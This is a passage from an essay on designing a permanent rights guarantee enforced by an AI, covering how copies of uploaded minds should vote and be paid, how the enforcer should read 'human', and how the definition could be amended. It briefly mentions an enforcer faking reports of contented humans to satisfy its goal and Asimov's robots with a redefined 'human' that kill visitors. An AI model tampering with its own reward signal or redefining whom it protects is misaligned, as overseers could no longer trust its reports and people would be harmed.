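The third answer is that copies become different people once they have diverged enough. Suppose Ines was fifty when the engineer copied her. After *t* more years, the share of each copy's life that the other did not live is *t*/(50 + *t*), which reaches 10 per cent after about five and a half years. Any threshold would be arbitrary, and people could manipulate it. A copy running at a thousand times human speed would pass 10 per cent in two days. Someone who wanted to keep copies below the threshold could force them to exchange memories every night.

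The enforcer can count copies differently for different rights. Protection from suffering should apply to each copy immediately, because each can suffer. A debt that Ines ran up before the split could bind both copies, since both remember borrowing the money. Voting is harder, because giving a second copy its own vote reduces everyone else's influence.

### What fast copying does to votes and incomes

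Let *N* be the number of other voters and *n* the number of copies of one person, including the first upload. If each copy has a vote, their share of the total is:

- *n*/(*N* + *n*)

If each copy of an upload has one vote, ten million copies match ten million other voters. If the upload and all its copies double once a day, there are about 8.4 million of them after 23 days and 16.8 million after 24. After 33 days, they would outnumber an electorate of eight billion.

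The table assumes ten million other beneficiaries and a fund that pays out $400 billion a year, or $40,000 each before the copying starts.

| Days of doubling | Copies | Share of the vote | Income per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 131,000 | 1.3% | $39,500 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 9.5% | $36,200 |
| 24 | 16.8 million | 63% | $14,900 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 99% | $369 |

Copies could swing an election well before they became a majority. If the other voters split 50.5 per cent to 49.5 per cent, the losing side trails by 100,000 votes, and the copies could reverse that result on day 17. If the enforcer had promised everyone a fixed $40,000 instead of a share, the annual bill would rise from $400 billion to about $43 trillion by day 30.

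A population of digital copies could double daily only if there were enough computers to run it. But *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that companies can build hardware rapidly as long as the hardware's output covers its cost. The guarantee could also finance the copying. If an upload costs $1,000 a year to run, one copy's guaranteed income of $40,000 a year would pay to run forty.

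Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds' ability to copy themselves creates a conflict between three principles that work well together in a human population: political equality, state aid without discrimination, and the freedom to reproduce. If all three apply to digital minds, those that copy themselves fastest will control the government and exhaust the budget for a basic income. Equal payments would fall towards the running cost of a digital mind, which is less than a human needs to live on. If the state instead spent each dollar where it did the most good, it would fund another year of life for a digital mind rather than another day for a human.

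This is why they think society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. Changing the voting rule would not save the basic income, which also needs limits on reproduction. With digital minds, it would need those limits almost immediately.

Shulman and Bostrom use a human analogy to argue that such limits need not be a prejudice against machines. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, governments would surely restrict it, because otherwise a few irresponsible parents would bankrupt the welfare system.

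Copies of Ines would probably stop voting as a bloc over decades, as they led different lives and changed their minds, but an election could take place within a month of the copying. A locked-in guarantee would stop a majority of copies from abolishing the rights it lists, but they could still decide everything else, including taxes on wealth above the guaranteed minimum.

### Hanson's copy economy

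Robin Hanson has given the most detailed account of what a society of copies might be like. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines that brain emulations, or "ems", arrive before other human-level AI. Employers copy the workers who suit them best, so most ems descend from a few hundred very productive humans. Copies of the same person form a clan. Competition between ems pushes wages down to roughly what it costs to run an em, while the economy doubles every month or so. Humans can no longer earn a living by working, but those who own land or shares can become rich.

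Some of Hanson's ems exist for only a few hours. A busy em copies itself to do one task, and the copy then ends or retires to a slower speed. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to make owners erase obsolete minds and reuse the hardware for newer ones. They suggest that a mind that would die young but could live for a very long time might have an especially strong claim to resources to extend its life.

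A digital copy made for one task might remember fifty years of life and be deleted by the evening. A guarantee written for humans doesn't suit such a copy, because an annual income would be useless to it and it needs a right not to be deleted. But if the enforcer let every temporary copy go on living, the population would grow with every task people delegated to one. To honour the right, the enforcer would have to limit how many such copies people could make.

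Hanson's scenario may be partly out of date, because AI that does not copy anyone's brain already does much of the work he assigned to ems. So employers may have less reason to copy Ines for her labour, but someone could still copy her for her vote, or she could copy herself for company.

### Five ways to count votes

The next table shows what share of the vote ten million copies of Ines would hold if there were ten million other voters, all biological.

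| Rule | Copies' share at first | Copies' share after 18 years |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | 50% | 50% |
| One vote per original person, split among copies | 0.00001% | 0.00001% |
| Votes only for licensed copies, with 1,000 licences | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| An 18-year wait for new copies | 0.00001% | 50% |
| Two-thirds of the vote reserved for biological humans | 33% | 33% |

Under **one vote per copy**, the enforcer counts every mind running on election day. Nobody loses a vote because of how they came into existence, so this rule is the fairest to a copy that never asked to be made, but it is also the easiest to exploit. A rich candidate could start ten million copies the night before an election and delete them the day after, which would be both fraud and mass murder. The rule also wrongs the other voters, because their influence then depends on who owns the most computers. If the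 owner controls how the copies vote, the copies have no real vote either. The US Constitution of 1787 had a similar effect when it counted three-fifths of enslaved people in allocating seats in Congress, which gave slaveholding states extra power based on people who could not vote.

Under a rule of **one vote per original person**, each of *n* copies casts 1/*n* of a vote, so Ines gains no voting power by copying herself. But if a thief stole her file, edited nine copies to support the thief's party and ran them, those copies would hold 90 per cent of her vote. That would be unfair to Ines, the victim of the crime. The rule is also unfair to copies that have lived apart for decades and share only a distant past, because they must still split one vote.

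Shulman and Bostrom suggest a variation that avoids the first problem by requiring whoever creates the copies to share their own vote with them. A thief who ran nine copies of Ines would be left with a tenth of a vote, and Ines would keep all of hers. The copies would still have only a tenth of a vote each, though they did nothing wrong. The rule also needs a provision for companies, which have no vote to share.

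Whether splitting a vote is fair depends partly on what voting is for. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, discusses this in *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*. One purpose might be to gather many perspectives and find the truth. If 101 independent voters each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. But 101 copies that reason identically from the same evidence are right only 60 per cent of the time, so counting them all is no more accurate than counting one. Another purpose might be to let people's preferences decide the outcome. In that case, Sebo observes, it doesn't matter that many minds reached the same preference in the same way, though we might still worry about the tyranny of the majority.

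I find neither account complete, and real elections do some of both. But identical twins who always agree have two votes, and so do married couples who read the same newspaper. We don't reduce people's votes for agreeing with each other, so a drafter who makes copies share a vote should defend the rule as a protection against mass-producing voters.

The enforcer could issue a fixed number of licences a year and let only licensed copies vote. It could also require a bond large enough to support the copy, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest for parents in their example of the baby reactor. A bond alone would not protect elections, because if it cost $100,000, a billionaire could buy ten thousand votes and a government could buy millions. A lottery for the licences would be safer than letting officials choose who gets them, since officials could favour people whose copies would support them.

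Requiring a licence to copy a digital mind wrongs any unlicensed copy, much as China's birth limits wronged unregistered children. The enforcer can't delete the copy, because that would kill a rights-holder. It could make the creator pay for the copy's upkeep, but some creators couldn't afford it. It would therefore have to prevent unlicensed copying, and Bostrom and Shulman accept that this means monitoring any computer, including private ones, that could run such minds. They compare this monitoring to child protection, since an owner could also imprison or abuse a copy without anyone outside the machine noticing.

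**A waiting period** would give new copies the vote only after a fixed time, such as the 18 years a child has to wait. Other voters would have time to respond, and the copies could develop their own opinions. A patient faction could still make ten million copies now and win in 18 years, and its rivals would have a reason to do the same. The period has to run in calendar time, because a copy at a thousand times human speed would live through 18 years in less than a week. But that copy would then experience the wait as 18,000 years. The rule wrongs any copy that already has an adult's understanding of politics and remembers voting. In an economy like Hanson's, owners would delete most copies before they qualified.

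**A reserved share or separate chamber.** Biological humans keep a fixed fraction of the vote, or elect one chamber of parliament, and every law needs that chamber's consent. No number of copies can then outvote them. But ten million copies of Ines could still take over the digital chamber and leave every other upload without influence, so that chamber would need its own counting rule. The arrangement could also become absurd if most people uploaded. If only a thousand people kept their biological bodies, they would have a veto over everyone else, much as a handful of voters at Old Sarum, an almost deserted site in England, elected two members of Parliament until 1832. People who uploaded gradually would lose their place in the biological chamber at some disputed moment during the surgery.

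None of these rules both gives a full vote to every copy that never asked to exist and protects elections from mass copying. If the enforcer punished people who copy themselves but exempted innocent copies, Ines could arrange for a friend to "steal" her file and run ten million innocent copies. Even if she copied herself openly, each copy could say that it didn't make the decision. But each would remember making it, so it is reasonable to hold both the original and the copies to terms that Ines accepted beforehand, provided the terms treat them alike.

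It is probably best to license the creation of copies and limit how fast they can join the electorate. Copies could wait in a queue, with a lottery for places and a cap on the number from any one original. If copies could add at most 1 per cent to the electorate each year, and the number of other voters stayed the same, they would take about 70 years to match those voters in number, instead of 24 days. Meanwhile, the law would protect every copy from deletion and abuse and give it a payment that covered its running costs. Paying a copy less than a biological human need not be unfair if the copy can live as well on $1,000 as the human can on $40,000. Copies in the queue might wait decades to vote, but a cap on creation would keep the queue short, and the law could change the cap if people came to trust the copies.

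### Super-beneficiaries

So far, this section has assumed that each copy has roughly the same needs as one human. Shulman and Bostrom also consider "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who objected to utilitarianism in 1974 by imagining a "utility monster" that gains more from every sacrifice than its victims lose. Total utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone else for the monster's benefit.

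Digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in several ways:

- They could be cheap to run. If the energy that supports one human for a month supports ten digital minds for a year, it buys 120 times as much life.
- They could run fast, and live through thousands of years in one calendar year.
- Engineers could remove the boredom that wears down human pleasures.
- Engineers could give them wishes that are trivial to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

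For the last kind, the conclusion depends on what well-being is. Someone whose only wish is for fourteen stars to exist has everything they want, but many people would hesitate to say their life is going well. The first two kinds are harder to dismiss because they involve only ordinary human lives that cost less or go by faster.

Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't solve the problem either. Most people think public aid should go where it helps most when needs are otherwise equal. If Ines's neighbour needs $40,000 to live for a year and forty uploads could live for a year on the same money, the money should go to the uploads under that principle.

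Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing all future resources:

- (A) Humans get 100 per cent.
- (B) Super-beneficiaries get 100 per cent.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

For someone who wants as much well-being as possible, C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B. For an ordinary human, C might be more than 90 per cent as good as A, since a person would have little use for most of a universe. If Ord's estimate of the number of reachable galaxies is right, humanity's 0.01 per cent would be two million galaxies, or about 25 million stars for each person alive today. People who disagree about morality therefore have good reason to agree on C in advance rather than gamble on getting A or B.

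It is hard to make the agreement last. Once super-beneficiaries vastly outnumber humans, they may think it wasteful to leave us two million galaxies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to keep the agreement, but ask whether it is acceptable to engineer a mind's consent before it exists. We bring up children to respect our institutions, yet many people would object to editing an embryo's genes for the same purpose. A locked-in guarantee removes the need to design the whole population this way, because only the enforcer has to be loyal to the agreement.

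The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), fears that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. That would be option B, and someone who shares the fear could reasonably ask for the human share to be secure before anyone creates super-beneficiaries. One could also refuse to create them at all, though this doesn't help once they exist. On the view that morality is about making existing people happy rather than creating more happy people, nobody wrongs a super-beneficiary by never creating it.

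The compromise also needs to define its beneficiaries. If the 0.01 per cent reserved for humans belongs to "every human" and each copy of Ines counts as one, her copies can claim nearly all of it. The fixed fraction protects the human share from other digital minds, but the compromise also needs a rule for counting copies to stop one person's copies from taking most of that share.

### AIs that were never human

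An AI that is not a copy of anyone's brain can double in number as fast as Ines's upload. If it had a vote, the same formula would apply. But its claims differ from those of Ines's copies. The makers promised Ines a vote, and her copies remember having it. A new AI has lost nothing and is not a party to a promise made to humans. If it can suffer, it has a claim not to be mistreated, but that claim comes from its moral status and not from the guarantee.

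Shulman and Bostrom note that some digital minds might differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat. Treating such a mind differently from a human need not be unfair discrimination, because it may need different things. They add that this reasoning doesn't apply to emulations of human brains. Giving each original person one vote, split among their copies, makes sense only for uploads. An AI has no human original, and its maker could create a million slightly different versions and call each one an original.

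William MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, because digital beings can reproduce faster, use less energy and live where humans can't. In Forethought's essay on improving the future, he says that if they had the same rights as humans, they would soon have almost all the votes and determine the course of society. In a July 2026 *Guardian* article, published in Spanish by elDiarioAR as *¿Podría la IA tener conciencia?*, he and Lucius Caviola wrote that within a few years of creating the first AIs that matter morally, we could have so many that their collective interests would outweigh those of all living humans.

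Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, quoted that prediction in Mint and called it unacceptable to anyone who cares about humanity's future. *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) argues that AIs are not conscious, that consciousness is very likely biological, and that an AI which believes it has rights may be impossible to control. He particularly objects to Anthropic training its model Claude on a document that treats the model's moral status as uncertain. He says that when Claude expresses the same uncertainty, this results from the training and is not evidence of an inner life.

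The two sides are closer on votes than this suggests. MacAskill and Caviola also think it is too risky to let AIs vote or own property now, though they oppose ruling it out forever, as some US state bills would. According to the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026), Suleyman would change his mind if new evidence emerged, though he would not respond by giving conscious AIs rights. He thinks building them would be reckless, and if consciousness began to emerge in training, he would want all AI development to stop until engineers could remove it.

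Suleyman in effect chooses one of Shulman and Bostrom's two options, regulating creation, and sets the permitted number of conscious AIs at zero. That would prevent the voting problem if everyone obeyed, but if someone broke the rule, the ban would leave open how to treat the resulting AIs. If it covered every conscious machine, it would also forbid Ines's upload, although she is fatally ill and has no other way to go on living. Suleyman's argument about training is weaker in her case, because an upload would talk about its feelings as a result of the scan, not because a company trained it to.

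A guarantee could allow uploads under strict limits on copying and leave the rights of other AIs to later law. It would still have to protect its human beneficiaries if that law gave AIs the vote. Otherwise, a company that could not get a licence to copy Ines could build ten million new AIs with her opinions, who could all vote.

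## Applying the definition to cases its authors did not foresee

Even a guarantee with rules for embryos, enhanced people, uploads and copies covers only the cases somebody thought of. Suppose two uploads merge into one mind that remembers both lives and asks for a vote. If the text has no clause about mergers, the enforcer has to work out what "every human" means for this claimant. It can't stay neutral by waiting, because the claimant has no income or vote until it decides.

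Judges have the same problem with old constitutions. Some keep to what the writers understood the words to cover, and others follow the purpose behind the words.

### Concepts and conceptions

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explained the difference in a 1972 essay in The New York Review of Books. He imagined telling his children not to treat other people unfairly. He would have some examples in mind but would expect the children to apply the instruction to situations he had never considered. If one of them convinced him that something he had thought fair was unfair, he would say that his instruction had covered it all along. Dworkin called this appealing to the *concept* of fairness. If he had told them to settle hard cases by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, he would have laid down a particular *conception* of fairness.

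Dworkin read the broad clauses of the US Constitution as appeals to concepts. Execution was a standard punishment when the ban on "cruel and unusual" punishments became law, but he thought this did not settle whether execution is cruel. In his view, judges had to decide that for themselves, because the clause banned cruel punishments rather than whatever punishments its drafters considered cruel. He accepted that other aims, such as keeping the law predictable, might sometimes count against judges doing so.

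Finnveden and colleagues propose that an enforcer could consult stored copies of its founders, but it would have to choose its question carefully. It could ask the founders whether they had uploads in mind, to learn their conception of "human". If it instead asked them whether an upload is human, the question would be about the concept, and on Dworkin's view their opinion would have no special authority.

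The distinction suits "cruel" better than "human". People who disagree about cruelty are arguing about a wrong they all want to prevent. But two people could agree on every fact about an upload, and on how to treat it, and still disagree about whether to call it human. If the makers want the enforcer to reason from a purpose, they should state one. They could write, for example, that the guarantee exists so that new technology never deprives its beneficiaries of their livelihood or their voice in government. That purpose would favour giving Ines's upload her income and vote. It would also count against giving her copies ten million votes, because that would leave everyone else with little say.

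### *Dred Scott* and the founders' understanding

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) is the best-known attempt to apply a founding text as its authors understood it. Scott was an enslaved man whose owner had taken him to live in Illinois and Minnesota, where slavery was banned, and then back to Missouri. He sued for his family's freedom in a federal court, which could hear the case only if he was a citizen. The justices ruled against him seven to two.

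Chief Justice Roger Taney admitted that the words "all men are created equal" in the Declaration of Independence "would seem to embrace the whole human family". But he argued that its framers could not have meant to include enslaved Africans or their descendants, because their own conduct would then have flagrantly contradicted their principles. He concluded that "citizens" in the Constitution also excluded these people, even if they were free. In his view, later changes in public opinion could not change the word's meaning, and no state could make them citizens in the Constitution's sense.

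In dissent, Justice Benjamin Curtis used the same method and reached the opposite conclusion. Before the Constitution, free Black people born in at least five states had been citizens there, and those who met the ordinary qualifications could vote and had probably helped decide whether to adopt it. In 1778, South Carolina's delegates had asked Congress to insert "white" into a clause about the rights of "free inhabitants". Eight states voted against the change and two for it, with one divided.

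Many originalists, who defend the original meaning of the text, therefore think Taney broke their rules. National Review argues this about the other half of the ruling, which denied Congress the power to ban slavery in the western territories. As Curtis pointed out, an ordinance of 1787 had already contained such a ban.

The political scientist Mark Graber (1997), in *Desperately Ducking Slavery*, finds that every school of constitutional thought blames the *Dred Scott* decision on its rivals. Some say that Taney should have left slavery to Congress, others that he ignored the founders' intentions, and others that he followed those intentions when he should have followed justice. Graber argues that a sincere judge could have used any school's method to rule for or against Scott.

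Curtis had much better evidence about citizenship, so the case doesn't prove that original meaning leads to exclusion. But it does expose a weakness of the method, because an enforcer that faithfully applies its founders' understanding will also apply any prejudice that was part of it. If the delegates had voted to add "white" in 1778, Curtis would have lost some of his best evidence, even though Scott's claim to freedom would have been just as good.

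### *Edwards* and the living tree

Canada's constitution, the British North America Act of 1867, directed the Governor General to appoint "qualified persons" to the Senate. In 1927 five women from Alberta asked whether the phrase included women. Canada's Supreme Court unanimously ruled that it did not. Most of the judges relied mainly on the common law, which had barred women from public office.

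The women appealed to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London. In *Henrietta Muir Edwards and others v The Attorney General of Canada* (1929), Lord Sankey and his colleagues held that women were "persons" and could become senators. They described the Act as "a living tree capable of growth and expansion within its natural limits". The Canadian judge Robert Sharpe writes in *The Persons Case and the Living Tree Theory of Constitutional Interpretation* that Sankey departed from a long line of cases and adopted a progressive theory of how to read a constitution.

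Yet much of the judgment is about the Act's wording. Where the Act limits a right to men, it uses the phrase "male British subject". It also lets "any person" use English or French in certain courts, which can hardly mean only men. The judges mentioned that John Stuart Mill had tried to win British women the vote in 1867 by replacing "man" with "person" in a bill. They gave little weight to the absence of women from Canadian legislatures before 1867, because custom would have stopped any woman from claiming a seat.

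The case supports reading by purpose less strongly than the image of the tree suggests. Women were a familiar group in 1867, and the word "person" could already include them. The dispute was about whether an old custom excluded them. With an upload, people disagree about whether the word applies at all, and the phrase "natural limits" doesn't help settle that.

*Edwards* shows why drafters who use a narrower term in one place should check every place where they left it out. Suppose the guarantee reserves one chamber of parliament for "biological humans" and promises an income to "every human". An enforcer that reasoned as the London judges did would infer that the income is not only for biological humans.

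### A purpose can also exclude people

Reading a guarantee by its purpose can shut outsiders out as well as protect them. The Fourteenth Amendment, which reversed *Dred Scott* on citizenship in 1868, makes citizens of "all persons born or naturalized in the United States" and subject to its jurisdiction. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to deny citizenship to children whose mothers were in the country unlawfully or temporarily, unless the father was a citizen or lawful permanent resident. In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the order. The majority noted that the clause contains none of the order's key words, such as "mother", "father" and "lawful".

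Five justices held that the Constitution itself protects the children. WXXI News' *What the Supreme Court did on the final day of its term* (2026) reports that a sixth agreed only that a federal statute does. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, relying on the amendment's purpose. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court strikes down Trump's birthright citizenship executive order in landmark decision* quotes him as writing that the amendment was designed to secure equal rights for freed slaves, and that others had since "repurposed" it. His appeal to purpose would have excluded children whom the amendment's general words protected. Irish judges also relied on their amendment's purpose to exclude frozen embryos from "the unborn", while German judges read a guarantee of dignity broadly enough to include the fetus.

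The safest way to apply a locked-in guarantee is to start with its general words and add no exceptions that the authors did not write. The enforcer should turn to the stated purpose only when the words leave a case open. This rule would have produced the right result for Scott, the Alberta women and the children. The words don't settle the upload's claim, so the enforcer has to decide it by the stated purpose.

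### When the enforcer's picture of the world changes

Judges and founders mostly share a picture of the world. An AI that keeps learning may replace its picture entirely, and its instructions may then refer to things that are missing from the new one. Peter de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology is an agent's model of what exists. Suppose an AI has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the AI then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has to work out what its goal means in the new theory before it can continue pursuing it.

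Let *O*₀ be the old model, *O*₁ the new one, and *U* the function that gives each state of *O*₀ a value. The agent needs a translation φ from states of *O*₁ to states of *O*₀. It can then value a new state *s* by translating it first:

- value of *s* = *U*(φ(*s*))

De Blanc tried this on a toy example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers there are five positions. De Blanc's program searched for translations in both directions that best preserved what each move does and what the agent sees at each position. The translations could give probabilities instead of a single answer. In the best of ten runs, the program split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle positions. It matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, so the agent still had a reason to walk to the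 right-hand end.

The method works here because the two corridors have nearly the same structure. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He also considers avoiding the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own sensor readings, which a new theory doesn't change. He rejects this because we care about the world, and the agent might manipulate the readings. An enforcer whose goal was to receive reports of contented humans could write the reports itself.

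Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has studied a related failure that he calls *model splintering*. Features that always occurred together in an AI's training can separate in a new situation, and a concept that used to be clear can then be extended in several ways. In a test for image classifiers that he helped to design, the labelled pictures of smiling faces have the word "happy" printed on them, and the others have the word "sad". A classifier can get all of them right by reading the word or by looking at the face. Only a picture in which the two conflict, such as a smiling face with the word "sad" printed on it, reveals which it has learned. Armstrong wants an AI to work out the possible extensions, notice when they conflict, and then ask people or act cautiously.

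### An upload meets a learned definition

Suppose the enforcer learned the word "human" from examples and describes each example by three features: a human body, a human mind and human parents. In its examples, people have all three, and dogs, rocks and simple programs have none. Three yes-or-no features can combine in eight ways, and the examples include only two. A rule could classify each of the other six either way, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit all the examples.

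Many of those rules are absurd, such as one that excludes a being for having a human mind. If we require that gaining a human feature never removes a being from the class, 18 rules remain. Ines's upload has a human mind but no human body and no parents in the ordinary sense. Five of the 18 rules include it and 13 exclude it. This split shows how much the training left open, but the counts are not odds, because some rules are far more natural than others.

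The table gives six of the simpler rules. The second claimant is a person grown from a fully synthetic genome, and the third is a permanently comatose patient.

| Rule the enforcer might have learned | Upload (mind only) | Synthetic-genome person (body and mind) | Comatose patient (body and parents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a human body | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has a human mind | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has human parents | No | No | Yes |
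| Has at least two of the three | No | Yes | Yes |
| Has all three | No | No | No |
| Has any of the three | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Comatose patients exist today, so the trainers could add them to the examples and label them human. That would eliminate five of the 18 rules. Of the remaining 13, four would accept the upload and nine would reject it. The enforcer would learn from the patients that a working mind isn't necessary for being human, but not whether it is enough. It can't learn that from any example in today's population, because nobody alive has a human mind without a human body.

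The makers could label imaginary uploads in advance, but this only works for cases they can imagine. For the rest, the enforcer should keep several rules that fit its examples and compare their answers. If the rules agree, it can decide the case at once. If they disagree, as they do about Ines, it should treat the case as doubtful and refer it to whoever the text appoints. An enforcer that keeps only one rule may apply whichever it happened to learn, without anyone knowing that other rules also fit the examples.

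### Deliberate redefinition

In Isaac Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), robots obey a law that forbids them to harm a human being. The people of the planet Solaria deliberately give their robots a bad definition of "human", which includes only people with a Solarian accent, and leave them behind when they abandon the planet. The robots kill visitors from other worlds without breaking the law as they understand it. Gladia, who was born on Solaria, can still command them by speaking in her old accent.

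The Solarians kept the law but narrowed the meaning of "human" in it, so that their robots recognised only people with a Solarian accent. A locked-in guarantee would have the same weakness if its makers protected the text but let someone retrain the part of the enforcer that recognises humans, so they need to protect both. They could also keep a permanent set of clear cases, with people of every age, language, ancestry and degree of disability, and require every new version of the enforcer to recognise all of them before it takes over. Solaria's robots would have failed this check because they did not recognise foreigners as human. Accent is also a poor test because it excludes real people and admits impostors who can imitate it.

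There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 of how language models judge the status of embryos, uploads or enhanced people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to run one. It distinguishes moral status from moral competence, the ability to recognise what matters morally and judge it well, and observes that a language model can answer from several incompatible moral viewpoints rather than a single stable one. If an enforcer were like this, its decision about Ines might depend on how somebody phrased her claim.

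A useful test would describe the same claimant in different words, change irrelevant details such as a name, and count how often the model's verdict changed. It should also vary who gains from the answer, to check whether a powerful party can steer the model. Good results would not be enough to trust a model as an enforcer, because a model can be consistently wrong, as Asimov's robots were in applying their definition.

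### Rules for doubtful cases

Some cases will still be doubtful, and the enforcer needs a default for them. It could presume inclusion and make whoever wants to exclude the claimant prove their case. The judges in *Edwards* did this when they told anyone who asked why "person" should include women that "the obvious answer is why should it not". The 2026 ruling on citizenship by birth describes a similar presumption from 1862, when Abraham Lincoln's attorney general, Edward Bates, wrote that every person born in the country was "prima facie a citizen", meaning a citizen unless somebody showed otherwise.

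The strength of the presumption should depend on the cost of each mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the claimant really belongs in the class, *E* the cost of wrongly excluding it and *I* the cost of wrongly including it. Inclusion has the lower expected cost when:

- *p* > *I*/(*I* + *E*)

If wrongful exclusion is 99 times as bad as wrongful inclusion, the enforcer should include anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of belonging. This seems reasonable for a single claimant who might be a person in need.

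The presumption was safe in *Edwards* because nobody could create more women to fill the Senate, but a company can create minds whose status is in doubt. If *I* and *E* both grow in proportion to the number of claimants, the threshold stays the same. But the harm from wrongly granting votes grows faster than the number of claimants, because a thousand mistaken votes will rarely change a national election, while ten million could decide every one.

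The enforcer could instead **weigh each claim by its probability**. Jeff Sebo's 2018 paper *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* sets out this option, which multiplies the chance that a being is sentient by the moral weight it would have if it were. A program with a 1 per cent chance of being a rights-holder would receive 1 per cent of a $40,000 income, or $400 a year, and a hundredth of a vote.

A fractional payment of $400 may not keep the program running if it is a person, and is wasted if it isn't. Fractions are also easy to exploit. If a program costs $10 a year to run, its owner can keep $390, so ten million programs would earn $3.9 billion. They would also have 100,000 votes in total, enough to swing a close election. If the programs all have the same design, then probably either all of them are persons or none is, so there is about a 99 per cent chance that all 100,000 votes went to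 programs that aren't persons.

The enforcer could ignore very small probabilities, but people disagree about how small is small enough. Sebo and Robert Long argued in 2023 that a being deserves some moral consideration if it has at least a one in a thousand chance of being conscious. That is a low threshold for protecting a being from torment, and they did not propose it as a test for voting. If the enforcer used it to decide who receives payments, manufacturers would build beings whose chance of being conscious was just above it.

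Under **provisional protection**, a doubtful claimant gets some safeguards now and the rest if the evidence improves. The philosopher Jonathan Birch defends a related approach in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He calls a being a *sentience candidate* if the evidence supports a realistic possibility that it has experiences, and argues for precautions proportionate to the risk. He would have panels of ordinary citizens judge what is proportionate, because that judgment depends on values as well as science. Under his approach, the enforcer can forbid cruelty to a doubtful upload without first assigning a probability to its being conscious.

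The enforcer would still have to decide which beings are candidates. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) defines a digital mind as a system that has a number of observable traits from a list, and leaves open whether such a system really has experiences. Inspectors could use such a list to sort claimants quickly, but manufacturers could also use it to design systems that qualify.

Even modest safeguards become expensive in bulk. Keeping ten million doubtful minds running at $1,000 a year each would cost the enforcer $10 billion a year. Someone could also build doubtful minds into a weapon so that nobody was allowed to switch it off. The enforcer could pause such minds and store their files, which would cost less and allow it to restart them later. But if they are people, pausing them for a century separates them from everyone they know.

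Applying any of the three rules is unsafe without considering how the doubtful case came about. The enforcer should presume inclusion when nobody can use a claimant's existence to multiply votes or payments, as with a baby from an unfamiliar kind of embryo. Anyone who plans to make large numbers of minds of doubtful status should have to settle that status first, or else pay for the minds' upkeep and accept that they can't vote until it is settled. This would delay justice for any of them that are people, so the text should require the enforcer to keep investigating. The ban on cruelty should cover all of them from the start, however many there are, because it gives their maker no money or votes.

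## Changing the definition after the guarantee is in force

Interpretation can't fix every mistake in the definition, because some will be worded too plainly to reinterpret. Suppose the makers write that only living organisms can be beneficiaries, and a century later nearly everyone agrees that Ines's upload is conscious and ought to have an income and a vote. If nobody can change the definition, the enforcer has to exclude her for as long as the guarantee lasts. But if people can change it, a later majority could use that power to remove a minority it dislikes. An enforcer that controlled the news could also persuade people to remove whoever cost the most to support.

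### Ordinary amendment

Most constitutions allow amendments but make them harder to pass than ordinary laws. Suppose a change to the beneficiary definition needs the votes of three-quarters of the beneficiaries. A group with less than a quarter of the votes then can't prevent its own removal, and one with more than a quarter can keep newcomers out. Raising the requirement to 95 per cent protects smaller minorities from removal but also lets just over 5 per cent of beneficiaries block every admission.

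A demanding amendment procedure can be almost as restrictive as a ban on amendments. Three-quarters of the states must ratify an amendment to the US constitution, so thirteen states can stop one. The thirteen smallest have less than 5 per cent of the population. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* counts fifteen amendments in the first third of the constitution's life, seven in the second and five in the third. The decline is less steep than it looks, because ten of the first fifteen were the Bill of Rights, which the states ratified together. But the states have not ratified an amendment since 1992.

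Voters can also narrow a class without expelling anyone. In 2004, 79 per cent of Irish voters approved an amendment under which birth in the country no longer guaranteed citizenship. Existing citizens kept their status, but some children born later did not qualify. The people who lost most from the change could not vote on it because they had not been born.

### Unamendable clauses

The makers could instead prohibit amendments to the definition. Yaniv Roznai's *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* (2017) shows that unamendable provisions have become common. They appeared in 17 per cent of constitutions enacted between 1789 and 1944, 27 per cent of those enacted from 1945 to 1988, and 53 per cent of those enacted from 1989 to 2013. Courts in India, the Czech Republic, Turkey and Brazil may strike down an amendment that breaks such a limit, even if legislators followed the correct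 procedure.

Many of these clauses have a simple loophole. As Roznai (2014) points out, most of them do not protect themselves. Suppose article 1 promises every human an income and article 2 forbids amending article 1. A majority can get rid of the income in two steps:

- It repeals article 2, which nothing forbids.
- It repeals article 1, which is now an ordinary provision.

The makers can close the loophole by having article 2 forbid its own amendment too. In Roznai's theory of existing constitutions, the people can limit the power of amendment because they delegate it to the amending body, but they can still replace the whole constitution, as they do in a revolution. France's constitution of 1791 ruled out any amendment for ten years, but the monarchy it established fell within a year. A superintelligent enforcer that commanded every army could prevent any such revolution, so its unamendable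 clauses would be more permanent than any that lawyers have studied.

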